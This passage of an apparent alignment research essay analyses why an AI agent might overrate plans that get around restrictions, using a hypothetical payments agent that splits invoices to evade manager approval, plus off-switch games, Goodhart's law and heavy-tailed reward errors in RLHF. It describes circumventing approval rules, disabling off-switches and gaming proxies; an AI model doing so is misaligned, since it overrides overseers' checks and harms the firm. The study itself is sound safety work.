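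This is similar to shrinkage, except that the agent groups its present conclusion with its other conclusions, rather than a plan with other plans. The result depends just as heavily on the group. If getting around the rule truly served 500 of the 1,000 departments, the same agent would be right 90% of the time, and the outside view would support going ahead.

A commenter on Turner's proposal pointed out that the agent has to invent the simulated people from its own model of people. If that model is wrong, the simulations contain the same error. A payments agent that thinks finance departments care only about the number of invoices paid would simulate 1,000 departments that don't mind a missing signature. Splitting invoices would be the right decision in nearly all of them. Turner agreed, and said such hidden assumptions made him pessimistic about simple ways to implement the idea.

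### Rules that don't wait for the calculation

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky defends a stronger form of self-distrust. An *ethical injunction* is a rule never to do something, even when it seems right, because someone who thinks they have found an exception is far more likely to be mistaken. The essay is mainly about human ethics, but it introduces the idea with an AI whose goal system is unfinished. If this AI decides to deceive its programmers, something has probably gone wrong with its goals, so Yudkowsky would like a rule that shuts it down whenever it reaches that decision.

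The shutdown has to happen automatically. If the AI first weighs whether to shut down, it will use the same faulty goals that led it to choose deception, and will probably decide to keep running. At an earlier point, the AI may be able to foresee this and have a reason to keep the automatic shutdown rule. One reader replied that even an orderly shutdown relies on software that may be corrupted by then, so the programmers should cut the power instead.

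Yudkowsky considers the objection that someone who knows why they tend to be wrong can include those reasons in the calculation and then do whatever comes out best. He answers that the revised calculation may be corrupted too. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown an ethical rule nearly always argue for a more lenient one, although a more complicated world should sometimes require a stricter one. The optimizer's curse could produce the same pattern. If people reconsider a rule mainly when breaking it looks beneficial, their errors will favour breaking it more often than keeping it.

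One of his reasons applies only to humans. According to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, people may have evolved to seek power while sincerely believing they will use it for the common good, and then to use it for themselves. An AI with a different origin may not share that tendency. His other reason is that some actions occasionally end in disaster because of something the person deciding never considered, and an AI with an incomplete model of the world has the same problem.

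Injunctions can also do harm when the exception is real. During the Second World War, saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry that was carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman had found them on board and let them stay, and they decided not to warn him. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky says he can't condemn the decision, and he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every possible situation. He also wouldn't try to add one to a self-modifying AI without first working out the mathematics.

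An injunction for the payments agent would need a reliable trigger. A rule that stops the agent when it decides to "get around the approval rule" won't trigger if the agent describes the same plan as "paying in instalments".

### A mistake by whose standard?

Turner's argument and the shutdown rule both treat the decision to override people as a sign of error, but an agent can make that decision without erring by the standard of its own goal. When the payments agent splits a forged invoice and pays it, the firm loses money, while the agent counts one more invoice as settled. The agent would change its estimate if told that agents who split invoices usually settled fewer than they expected, but not if told only that most of them have goals their designers didn't intend.

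The outside view can correct this kind of error only if the agent treats its goal as an estimate of what somebody else wants. *The Off-Switch Game* analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch before a human presses it. If the robot takes its reward function for granted, it has an incentive to disable the switch, and an accurate prior about plans doesn't remove that incentive.

An override isn't always a mistake by the designers' standards either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier work on shutdown assumed that humans know everything the AI knows. They study the case in which the AI has private information. The payments agent might know that a supplier will close this evening unless it is paid, while the manager, who is on a plane, doesn't. If the manager would have approved the payment, splitting the invoice gives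 the department what it wants. The more often an agent knows something its overseers don't, the less its decision to overrule them suggests that it has made an error. But an agent that is wrong about the supplier would give the same reason for splitting the invoice.

### Searching through the correction's own flaws

Yudkowsky objects to the Bayesian remedy because everything the agent uses to correct its estimates is itself an estimate. If the prior or the noise estimates contain a large flaw somewhere, a search through very many plans will tend to find those the flaw makes the agent overrate.

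Suppose the payments agent considers 1,000 circumvention plans. Their true values average 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The agent knows these figures for 990 of the plans, but for the other ten it believes the error's standard deviation is only 1. It therefore gives those ten estimates a weight of 0.8 in the shrinkage formula instead of the correct 0.14.

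About 97% of the time, the agent then chooses one of the ten plans whose noise it misjudged. When it does, it expects about 106.8 invoices a day and gets about 101.2. The best of the 990 plans it judged correctly would have given it 102.4. If it considers 100,000 plans and again misjudges 1% of them, it expects 114 invoices and gets 102.4, so a longer search roughly doubles the shortfall.

The agent could adopt a prior about how reliable its noise estimates are. That would help if it knew roughly how often it misjudges them, but the new prior could also be flawed. Turner agrees that no general method avoids the curse, though he thinks it is often mild in practice. For example, someone comparing three research projects might wrongly reject one because they were grumpy when they considered it, which is a small loss. He expects the curse to be severe when an agent searches every possible plan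 for the highest score, and he would avoid building that kind of agent.

### Does a Bayesian agent know when it is wrong?

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, claimed that representing uncertainty properly could solve the problem of an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal. Demski (2019) disputes this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and withdraws his own similar claim that Bayesian reasoning gets rid of predictable disappointment.

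Demski's argument depends on calibration. Posterior means are calibrated when the prior is correct, but a real agent's prior is only a guess. The agent may see plan after plan fall short of its posterior mean and still not correct its overestimates, because Bayesian updating only moves belief among the hypotheses the agent started with. The usual guarantees require *realizability*, meaning that one of those hypotheses is true. The payments agent might consider only hypotheses that the bank freezes accounts at a fixed rate, such as one day in 50 or one in 200. If the bank instead freezes an account after the tenth split payment in a week, none of the agent's hypotheses is true, and its beliefs may never settle.

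A *calibrated learner* compares its past estimates with the results and corrects any consistent gap. If plans that it scored above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it would lower such scores, and a plan scored at 0.989 might then rank first. Demski thinks this deals with ordinary overestimates better than Bayesian updating does. However, the learner needs a record of similar cases, so this method does little for extreme estimates that the agent has rarely encountered. A payments agent that has hardly ever got around a restriction has too few past results to correct its estimates for most circumvention plans.

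He also doubts that a broad prior over goals would protect the correct one. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the finance department wants only speed and 40% sure that it also wants oversight. The ordinary plan is worth 400 under both hypotheses. Splitting the invoices is worth 410 if only speed matters and 390 if oversight matters too. It averages 402, so the agent splits them. In this example, the agent would prefer the ordinary plan only if the oversight hypothesis had a weight above one half, which is the threshold Demski gives for the worst case.

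Armstrong replied that this threshold assumes the correct goal loses value roughly in proportion to what is taken from it. If losing one key feature is disastrous, a much smaller weight is enough. For example, if splitting is worth nothing when oversight matters, the agent keeps to the ordinary plan as long as it gives the hypothesis that oversight matters a weight above about 2.4%. He accepted that realizability is necessary, but planned to define the correct goal as the result of a specified process for working out people's preferences, so that it would be among the hypotheses by construction. He added that the designers don't have to foresee every future problem if they have a definition by which a problem can be recognized when it arises.

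Demski agreed that such information reduces the problem, but wasn't convinced that it could remove the problem entirely. Armstrong's reply about steep losses seems right, but it helps only if the agent already represents the loss. For example, an agent that has never considered why managers approve large payments gives no weight to the disastrous outcome.

### A large curse without any noise

More data won't necessarily reveal a missing hypothesis. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a case in which the outcomes contain no randomness and the data are unlimited, yet the chosen option is worth nothing.

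In terms of the payments agent, let t be the share of large invoices that it splits. The benefit rises steadily with t, reaching 100 invoices a month when t is 0.99. Beyond that point the bank becomes suspicious, and the benefit falls to zero by the time t is 1. The agent has exact results for every value of t, but its model allows only a straight line that starts at zero. If the peak is at t₀, the best-fitting line is

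predicted benefit = 100 × (1 + t₀)/2 × t

With t₀ = 0.99, the line rises to 99.5 at t = 1. The agent therefore splits every large invoice, expects a benefit of 99.5 and gets zero. Its model is quite accurate overall, with a root-mean-square error of 5.8 invoices, because the line is badly wrong only in a narrow region near t = 1. But the agent maximizes the predicted benefit, so it chooses t = 1, where the line is highest.

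Collecting more data wouldn't change the fitted line, which is the same in every sample. For the same reason, it wouldn't help to choose the plan with one line and evaluate it with another fitted to separate data, although this corrects the curse when the errors are random. A penalty for noise wouldn't help either, because an agent that measures noise by how much its estimates vary between samples would find none.

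Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice, but they argue that realistic problems with many variables give a model more places to be wrong. They tested this by simulating programmes that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulated data so that no method of assignment could do better than chance. Standard methods, which use a fitted model to predict the results of assignments that nobody made, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were imaginary, and one of the research groups has since produced new estimates that don't rely on such a model.

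The alternative is to evaluate a new policy only on cases where people had been randomly assigned what the policy would have chosen. The payments agent could do this if somebody had split invoices at random. Otherwise it has to trust its model or try the plan.

### What happens as estimates improve

A more capable agent may correct many of these errors, but that doesn't make the restriction safer in every case. Suppose the agent compares one circumvention plan with the ordinary plan, and its estimates of the two are equally noisy, with independent errors. The table shows how often the agent gets around the restriction.

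| Noise in each estimate | True gain of −2 | True gain of 0.1 | True gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 51% | 61% |
| 1 | 8% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 56% | 99.8% |
| 0.05 | almost 0% | 92% | almost 100% |

Better estimates keep the agent from chasing illusory gains, but they also let it find real ones as small as a tenth of an invoice. The argument from small gains therefore applies better to a very accurate maximizer than to a mediocre one.

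A capable agent probably also considers more plans, which increases the overestimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, better accuracy can easily make up for this. Among equally good plans, halving the noise offsets an increase from a thousand plans to ten billion. Less noise doesn't give the same protection against a flaw like the straight line, and a longer search is more likely to find such a flaw.

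The agent can also improve its estimates deliberately. Dearnaley describes someone who has never seen lava but knows about campfires. They can throw in a twig and watch what happens, instead of jumping in or staying away forever. In his two-action example, an agent that could find out which hypothesis is true would take B whenever it was safe, and would average about 9.9 million instead of 1.98. An agent that avoids B for now therefore still has an enormous incentive to investigate it. He expects a cautious agent to widen the range of plans it trusts by running safe tests that take few resources.

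Some tests would themselves get around the restriction. The payments agent might learn how the bank responds to split payments by splitting one small bill that needs no approval, which breaks no rule. But to learn whether the manager notices, it has to split a large bill that does need approval. Testing may give the finance department some time and perhaps a warning, but if the tests show that splitting works, the agent's caution no longer keeps it from splitting payments to avoid approval.

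An agent that is unsure what people want can also ask them, and Dearnaley thinks it would have to keep asking. A participant in the discussion of Demski's essay argued that checking with the overseer is highly valuable whenever a plan would be very bad by the standard of one plausible goal. Demski answered that further investigation eventually stops being worth the effort. The agent will then maximize under the remaining uncertainty, and may still sacrifice one possible goal for the others.

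Asking questions also removes the uncertainty that made the agent defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People tell the AI it should let them switch it off, since it doesn't know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

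*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* discusses the same problem in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which a robot serves a human whose preferences it has to learn. The robot defers because the human knows more about those preferences than it does. If it learns them perfectly and stops deferring, that may do no harm. But a robot with a faulty model could become convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, and when they ask for chocolate, conclude that they are biased against admitting what they really like.

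## When the error lies in the goal: regressional Goodhart and heavy tails

In most of the errors so far, the agent misjudged how well a plan would serve its goal. But the goal itself may not match what the designers value.

The payments agent's goal counts the invoices it settles by the end of the day. The finance department also wants somebody to check large payments, because some invoices are forged or wrong. Let W be what a plan is worth to the department and U what it is worth by the agent's goal, so that

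U = W + E

U is a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for W, and E is the error in the proxy. Suppose the ordinary plan is worth 400 under both U and W. Splitting two large invoices is worth 401 by the agent's goal but only 398 to the department, because the department considers two unchecked payments as bad as three unpaid invoices. E is then 0 for the ordinary plan and 3 for splitting.

The U of a plan is the true value μ that the agent tries to estimate, and its estimate m adds the agent's own error ε. The apparent gain from splitting therefore has three parts:

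m₁ − m₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (E₁ − E₀) + (ε₁ − ε₀)

In this example, the first bracket is −2 and the second is +3. Better data or a better prior will shrink the third bracket but not the second, because the one-invoice gain from splitting is real by the agent's goal and spurious only to the department.

More accurate estimates make the department worse off, because the agent then finds such gains more reliably. On average, the agent's choices leave the department worse off by 1.2 invoices a day if the noise in the estimated difference is 5, and by 2 if the estimates are perfect.

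### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Yudkowsky calls the combination of this law and the optimizer's curse *Goodhart's curse*. Even if E averages zero across all plans, an agent that picks the plan with the highest U tends to pick one with a positive E. The agent doesn't need to know about the designers' mistake or want to exploit it, because plans with a large positive E are unusually common among those with a high U.

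Yudkowsky expects this to get worse as an AI becomes more capable, because a longer search will find smaller loopholes. Having the agent treat its goal as an estimate, and keep learning about the true target, doesn't solve this if the designers defined that target slightly wrongly. The agent will then learn the wrong target very accurately. For example, if the target is "whatever the manager approves when asked", the agent may learn that she approves almost anything late on a Friday afternoon.

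Yudkowsky also acknowledged that nobody had yet given a convincing account of when the curse applies. For example, if U and W follow bell curves and are positively correlated, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high W.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. The last column gives an example of each for the payments agent.

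| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high proxy value is partly a high error | Among many similar plans, the one that settles the most invoices tends to include some payments the department didn't want |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values occur where the usual relationship with the goal no longer holds | Settling 400 invoices a day is a sign of a well-run office, but settling 5,000 is a sign that the agent is paying duplicates |
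| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal | The agent marks unpaid invoices as settled |
| Adversarial | Other people or systems respond to the proxy for their own purposes | Suppliers notice that the agent pays small bills first, so they send five bills instead of one |

These failures often occur together. Splitting an invoice, for example, may be partly an extremal failure. When the department learned that a high count is a good sign, a manager was checking every large payment, and the relationship may not hold without her. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of change to using a wind gauge in winds stronger than it was built for, where it reads too low.

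They consider the regressional kind the simplest and say it can't be avoided, since selecting for high values of any inexact measure will make the measure diverge from the goal. How much harm this kind of error does depends on the distributions of W and E.

### When value and error both follow bell curves

Suppose W and E are independent and follow bell curves. Estimating W from U is then the same problem as estimating a plan's true value from a noisy estimate, so the shrinkage formula applies, with Var(W) in place of τ² and Var(E) in place of σ². A plan whose U is u above average has a W that is, on average, k × u above average, where

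k = Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(E))

For example, suppose W averages 100 invoices a day with a standard deviation of 4, and E has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. Then k = 16/25 = 0.64, and a plan that is 10 above average by the agent's goal is worth 6.4 more than average to the department. The table shows what happens when the agent picks the plan with the highest U from a set of independent plans.

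| Plans considered | Average U of the chosen plan | Average W of the chosen plan | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107.7 | 104.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 112.5 | 108.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 116.2 | 110.4 | 5.8 |

The department is more disappointed after a longer search, but it also gets a better plan.

Shrinking its own estimates helped the agent make better choices by its own goal, but it has no such reason to shrink U towards W. If k is the same for every plan, this doesn't affect its choice, because the plan with the highest U also has the highest expected W. But the designers probably wrote the goal with ordinary plans in mind, so E may vary more among circumvention plans. If the standard deviation of E is 8 among circumvention plans, k falls to 0.2 for those plans. The agent then chooses a circumvention plan with a U of 110 over an ordinary plan with a U of 105, even though the circumvention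 plan is worth 102 to the department on average and the ordinary plan is worth 103.2.

A proxy can still be useful for selecting good plans even when it no longer ranks the best ones well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that in the bell-curve case the correlation between U and W among the top-scoring plans falls extremely slowly towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome *benign* because W continues to rise.

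### When extreme errors are less rare

If errors follow a bell curve, each additional unit of error is harder to find than the last. Fewer than 1% of errors above 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. But if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, an example of a *power law*, then 51% of errors above 4 also exceed 5, and 97% of those above 100 also exceed 101. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, as they do under a power law.

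This changes how a plan is most likely to reach a very high U. If W and E both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to consist of 5 and 5 as of 0 and 10. If both have a density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)⁴, which has power-law tails, 0 and 10 is about 115 times as likely as 5 and 5. So under bell curves, a plan with a very high U tends to have a fairly high W and a fairly high E. When the tails are heavy, either W or E usually accounts for nearly all of U, and if E has the heavier tail, it is usually E that does.

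Suppose half of all plans are worth 96 to the department and half 104, and that E is independent of W, with mean zero and standard deviation 4. The agent picks at random from the plans whose U reaches a threshold. The table gives the average W of its choice for three distributions of E. In the exponential case, the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size in either direction. In the power-law case, the probability of an error above x is ½(1 + x/4)⁻³ for positive x.

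| Threshold for U | Bell curve | Exponential tails | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 102.7 | 103.0 | 103.5 |
| 104 | 103.7 | 103.6 | 103.7 |
| 108 | 103.9 | 103.6 | 103.1 |
| 120 | 104.0 | 103.6 | 101.9 |
| 200 | 104.0 | 103.6 | 100.5 |

Under the power law, the average W is highest when the agent accepts about 36% of the plans. Stricter selection than that gives the department less. A threshold of 200, which only about one plan in 35,000 reaches, is hardly better than no threshold. To reach it, a good plan needs an E of about 96 and a bad one needs about 104, and errors of those two sizes are almost equally common.

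The three columns match a general result for bounded W in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026). With independent errors, expected W rises to its maximum if the errors follow a bell curve, levels off below the maximum if they have exponential tails, and returns to the unselected average if they are heavy-tailed.

### The two theorems

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two theorems that also cover an unbounded W. Like the table, they model selection as accepting any plan whose U reaches a threshold t, and consider what happens as t rises. Their Theorem 5 has these conditions:

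- W and E are independent, and W has a finite mean.
- E is *subexponential*. If E₁ and E₂ are two independent errors, P(E₁ + E₂ > x) / P(E > x) approaches 2 as x grows. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is nearly always responsible.
- W has a sufficiently lighter tail than E. For some p > 1, tᵖ × P(W > t) / P(E > t) approaches zero.

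Under these conditions, the average W of the accepted plans returns to the average W of all plans. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

Theorem 6 also requires W and E to be independent and W to have a finite mean, but W must have no upper limit and E must have a light tail, meaning that P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) approaches zero as t grows. The average W of the accepted plans then grows without limit. Errors that follow a bell curve meet the tail condition, but errors with exponential tails don't, because their ratio stays constant.

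The proof of Theorem 5 compares how likely plans with different values of W are to be accepted. A plan with W = w needs an error above t − w. When t is very large and w is moderate, P(E > t − w) is almost the same as P(E > t), because a heavy tail is nearly flat that far out. Plans with moderate values of W therefore pass at almost the same rate, so their relative proportions barely change. Most of the proof shows that the other plans don't matter, because very low values of W are rare, plans seldom reach the threshold by combining a moderately large W with a moderately large E, and a W large enough to reach it alone is much rarer than an equally large E.

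Theorem 6 follows from comparing plans worth less than c with plans worth more than c + 1, for any level c. The worse plans need at least one more unit of error to reach the threshold t. With a light tail, that extra unit becomes ever less likely as t rises, so the worse plans become a negligible share of those accepted. Since this holds for every c, the average W of accepted plans grows without limit.

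If W has a much heavier tail than E, a very high U usually comes from a very high W. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's version, where W and E both follow power laws, the correlation between U and W among the top plans then approaches 1.

These results concern limits, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated choosing the option with the highest U from among 1 to 65,536. W had a standard deviation of 2, and E had a standard deviation of 1 wherever that was finite. With bell-curve errors, W kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, W rose and then began to fall. The fall began after about 100 to 1,000 options in five of six cases, and near the upper end of the range in the sixth. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, W never rose much above zero, its average without selection.

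Such a fall can happen even when U and W are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a bounded W and a power-law error. They conclude, as a rough guide, that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

### No better than not selecting

Despite the word "catastrophic", the limit in Theorem 5 is the average W of all plans. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical companion to the argument, includes a short proof that selection can't bring the average W below this if W and E are independent. Because of independence, plans with the same error e have the same average W as all plans. Those with W of at least t − e pass the threshold, and removing the lowest values can only raise an average or leave it unchanged. This holds for every e, so it holds for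 the accepted plans as a whole.

When a reader objected that ending up where one started isn't very bad, Kwa replied that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another. He added that for a very capable system, the unselected average may itself be terrible. A powerful agent that carries out a random plan may change the world considerably, while taking no action would leave it roughly as it is.

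In the payments example, "not selecting" means picking at random from all the plans the agent considered, which may include forging the manager's signature, rather than following the ordinary plan. If a typical circumvention plan is worth three invoices less to the department than the ordinary plan, extreme selection among circumvention plans with heavy-tailed errors will also leave the department about three invoices worse off.

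### Do real proxies have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to train language models. Engineers train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate text, then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract from that score a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the original model.

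If the reward has a heavy tail, this penalty may not be enough. Suppose the chance of a reward above x falls as 1/x³. A model could behave as before except in one output out of 100,000, where it gets a reward above a million. That raises its average reward by about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003, compared with about 0.19 for always choosing the better of two outputs. The model can therefore get a high average reward without writing text that is any better for people.

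Choosing the best of n outputs is a more limited kind of selection. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the reward grows only like a power of log n for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones but excludes power laws. This limits how large the errors become but doesn't guarantee that W improves.

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small ones. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the generated text roughly followed bell curves. Starling's scores on random text had a heavier tail than a bell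 curve, but the tests were also consistent with a light tail.

They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The sequences they found had only modestly higher rewards, and Llama was so unlikely to write them that making it do so would have required a large divergence.

These tests measure U, but the theorems depend on E. If W and E are independent, a light-tailed U rules out a heavy upper tail in E, because E's extreme values would also appear in U. If they are related, their extreme values might cancel in U, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

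A more serious limitation is that a sample contains little information about events too rare to be likely to appear in it. If one output in a million had an enormous error, a sample of 16,000 would include one only about 1.6% of the time, while a search through several million would probably find one. Gui and colleagues prove a related result, that no finite set of candidates can show that selection will keep helping in searches larger than that set. So the tests suggest that moderate selection with these two models isn't subject to Theorem 5, but they can't show what a much longer search would find.

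### When error and value are related

Both theorems assume that W and E are independent, and several alignment researchers objected that this is unrealistic. A proxy usually works well in the situations for which people chose it and may fail completely elsewhere, so its errors don't behave like independent noise. For example, smiling faces are a reasonable sign of happiness among ordinary people but not among mannequins. A human expert may be a good judge of ordinary research proposals but not of one written to manipulate its reader.

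Kwa answered that others had already studied goals that conflict with what people value, and that he and Thomas wanted to show that selection can fail even when the error is independent of value. In the paper, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real proxies seem to violate this independence assumption, and they warn that the obvious ways to weaken it make the theorem for light tails false.

In their counterexample, W follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If W is between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Otherwise there is no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of W, but selection soon stops helping. To reach a U of 10, a plan with no error needs a W of 10 standard deviations, whereas a plan with a W of 1 needs an error of only 4.5 standard deviations. Nearly all the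 selected plans therefore have a W between −1 and 1. Their average W seems to approach 1, rather than 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because plans near the top of that range need slightly smaller errors to reach the same U. In either case, the average no longer grows without limit.

Selection can do worse than picking at random even when all the errors follow bell curves. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies language models that write several answers and submit the one with the highest score. If correct answers have a higher average score but wrong answers have a wider spread of scores, choosing the top scorer from a few answers works better than picking at random, but choosing it from many works worse.

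The same thing can happen with plans. Suppose half of the agent's plans are acceptable to the finance department, and their U averages 103 with a standard deviation of 2. The other half are harmful, and their U averages 100 with a standard deviation of 3. Among plans with a U of at least 105, about 77% are acceptable. Among those with at least 109, exactly half are, because 109 is three standard deviations above both averages. Among those with at least 115, only about one in 290 is acceptable.

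Yano and colleagues estimate the number of options at which the highest scores of the two groups are about equal. With means μ and standard deviations σ, and the subscripts A and H for acceptable and harmful plans, it is

n* = exp((μ_A − μ_H)² / (2(σ_H − σ_A)²))

This gives about 90 plans in the example, but it is only a rough guide because it relies on an approximation that overstates the highest scores. The average highest scores are actually equal at nearly 900 plans, half of each kind.

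The loss can also be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every value of W, but a heavier tail where W is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average W falls without limit. A lighter tail isn't always safer. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, low values of W tend to come with large errors, and selection drives W to its minimum, with W falling faster when the error has a lighter tail.

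An even simpler case may describe many restrictions. If W and E follow bell curves but are correlated, each additional unit of U changes the expected W by

(Var(W) + Cov(W, E)) / Var(U)

This can be negative. Suppose the agent can settle more invoices by dropping checks that the department values, so that plans with a higher E tend to have a lower W. If the standard deviations of W and E are 4 and 6 and their correlation is −0.8, the department loses about 0.24 invoices for each additional invoice as measured by the agent's goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that W varies more than E.

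### What a small gain is worth to the designers

Suppose the ordinary plan has a U and a W of 100. Half of the circumvention plans are worth 101 to the department, and half are worth 93. The agent's goal overrates these plans by 3 on average because it doesn't account for the missing approval. The rest of the error is independent of W and has a standard deviation of 4. Circumvention plans therefore have an average U of 100 but an average W of 97.

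The agent knows every plan's U exactly and finds a circumvention plan with a higher U than the ordinary plan. The table shows the department's expected gain or loss under the same two error distributions as before.

| Gain by the agent's goal | Average gain to the department, bell curve | Average gain to the department, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| 10 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
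| 20 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| 100 | +1.0 | −2.4 |

In both cases, a gain of one invoice leaves the department worse off on average, because it is too small to make up for what the goal leaves out. If the errors follow a bell curve, the department benefits on average from any gain above about 3.9 invoices. Under the power law, it benefits only from gains between about 1.9 and 12.8 invoices, because gains above that range are more likely to come from a very large error.

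These figures apply only if the restriction protects something the goal omits. If the approval rule served no purpose and circumvention plans were worth 100 to the department on average, a gain of 1 would be good news.

An agent can select hard and still find only a small gain. It may have searched a million permitted plans and a million circumvention plans, and found that the best of each differ by one invoice. The strength of its selection is reflected in how far both plans are from the average. With the earlier bell curves and k = 0.64, one more unit of U is worth 0.64 to the department at any level of U. In the power-law example, raising the agent's gain from 99 to 100 changes the expected W by about −0.006, which gives the department no reason to prefer either plan.

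The designers could cap the goal, for example by giving the agent no extra credit for settling more than 420 invoices a day. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that limiting the reward can cause problems when real gains and losses are sometimes very large, as in stock trading. In the first payments example, the cap would stop the agent from preferring a plan because it appears to settle 5,000 invoices, but not from splitting invoices to settle 401 instead of 400.

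When the gain is that small, the two plans may be nearly identical, so most of the error in the goal cancels when the agent compares them, just as its own estimation errors do. If the goal gives too much credit for small invoices, it overrates both plans equally. The remaining error is in how the goal values the step that differs, which here is the manager's check.

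## What learning systems show

The payments agent and the sizes of its errors are invented. Researchers can measure such errors in systems that learn from data, though each experiment tests only part of the argument from small gains. The oldest evidence concerns the first step of that argument, the optimizer's curse.

### Q-learning

*Q-learning* is a standard way for an agent to learn from rewards. The agent keeps a number Q for every action in every situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, it moves the Q of the action it took towards

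r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that this rule takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so it tends to give values that are too high.

The overestimates also build on one another. Suppose the payments agent chooses every day among three equally good plans, each estimate has a noise of 5, and γ is 0.9. The highest of tomorrow's three estimates is 4.2 invoices too high on average, and today's estimates take over nine-tenths of that error. They also take over nine-tenths of whatever tomorrow's estimates inherited from the day after. If b is the average overestimate once learning settles down, then

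b = 0.9 × (b + 4.2)

so b is about 38 invoices, on a true total of 4,000.

The overestimate can change the agent's choice because it is larger for actions that lead to more options. Suppose the agent will have 10 plans to choose from tomorrow if it leaves the approval rule in place, and 1,000 if it disables the rule. Even if all of these plans are equally good, the highest estimate will be 7.7 invoices too high in the first case and 16.2 in the second. The agent multiplies these estimates by 0.9, so it overrates disabling the rule by about 7.7 invoices compared with leaving it in place. A Q-learner can therefore overvalue removing a restriction before it has found any particular plan that the restriction blocks.

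Hado van Hasselt's remedy, the *double estimator*, applies the earlier idea of choosing an action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another, independent set. This removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one, because the estimate equals, on average, the true value of the chosen action, which may not be the best one. In Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the estimate would average 0.68, although the best option is worth 1.

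### A predicted gain of 20%

More recent evidence for the same link comes from a model trained to help choose messages for people. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) used data from an earlier trial of about 680,000 customers of a large American pharmacy, who either received one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination or were in a control group. They trained a model on data from about 475,000 of these customers to predict how each person would respond to each message. A simple policy picks the message with the highest predicted response for each person.

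The model predicted that this policy would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. When the researchers evaluated it on about 203,000 other people from the trial, they estimated an increase of 3.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. The policy picks the message with the highest of 23 predictions for each person. If all the messages worked equally well and the prediction errors were independent and followed the same bell curve, the highest prediction would be too high by an average of about 1.9 times the errors' standard deviation.

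The 3.5% is also a rough figure, because the evaluation can use only people who happened to receive the message the policy would have picked. On average, that is about 4.5% of people, or some 9,000. The test shows that the model predicted a much larger gain than the data could confirm, but it can't establish precisely how much of that gain was illusory.

Bastani and colleagues also tried policies that stay closer to the original random assignment and depart from it mainly where the model predicts a large difference with little uncertainty. One of these had a similar estimated gain of 3.5%, this time statistically significant, but the model's forecasts for these policies were still far too optimistic.

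### Choosing among many answers

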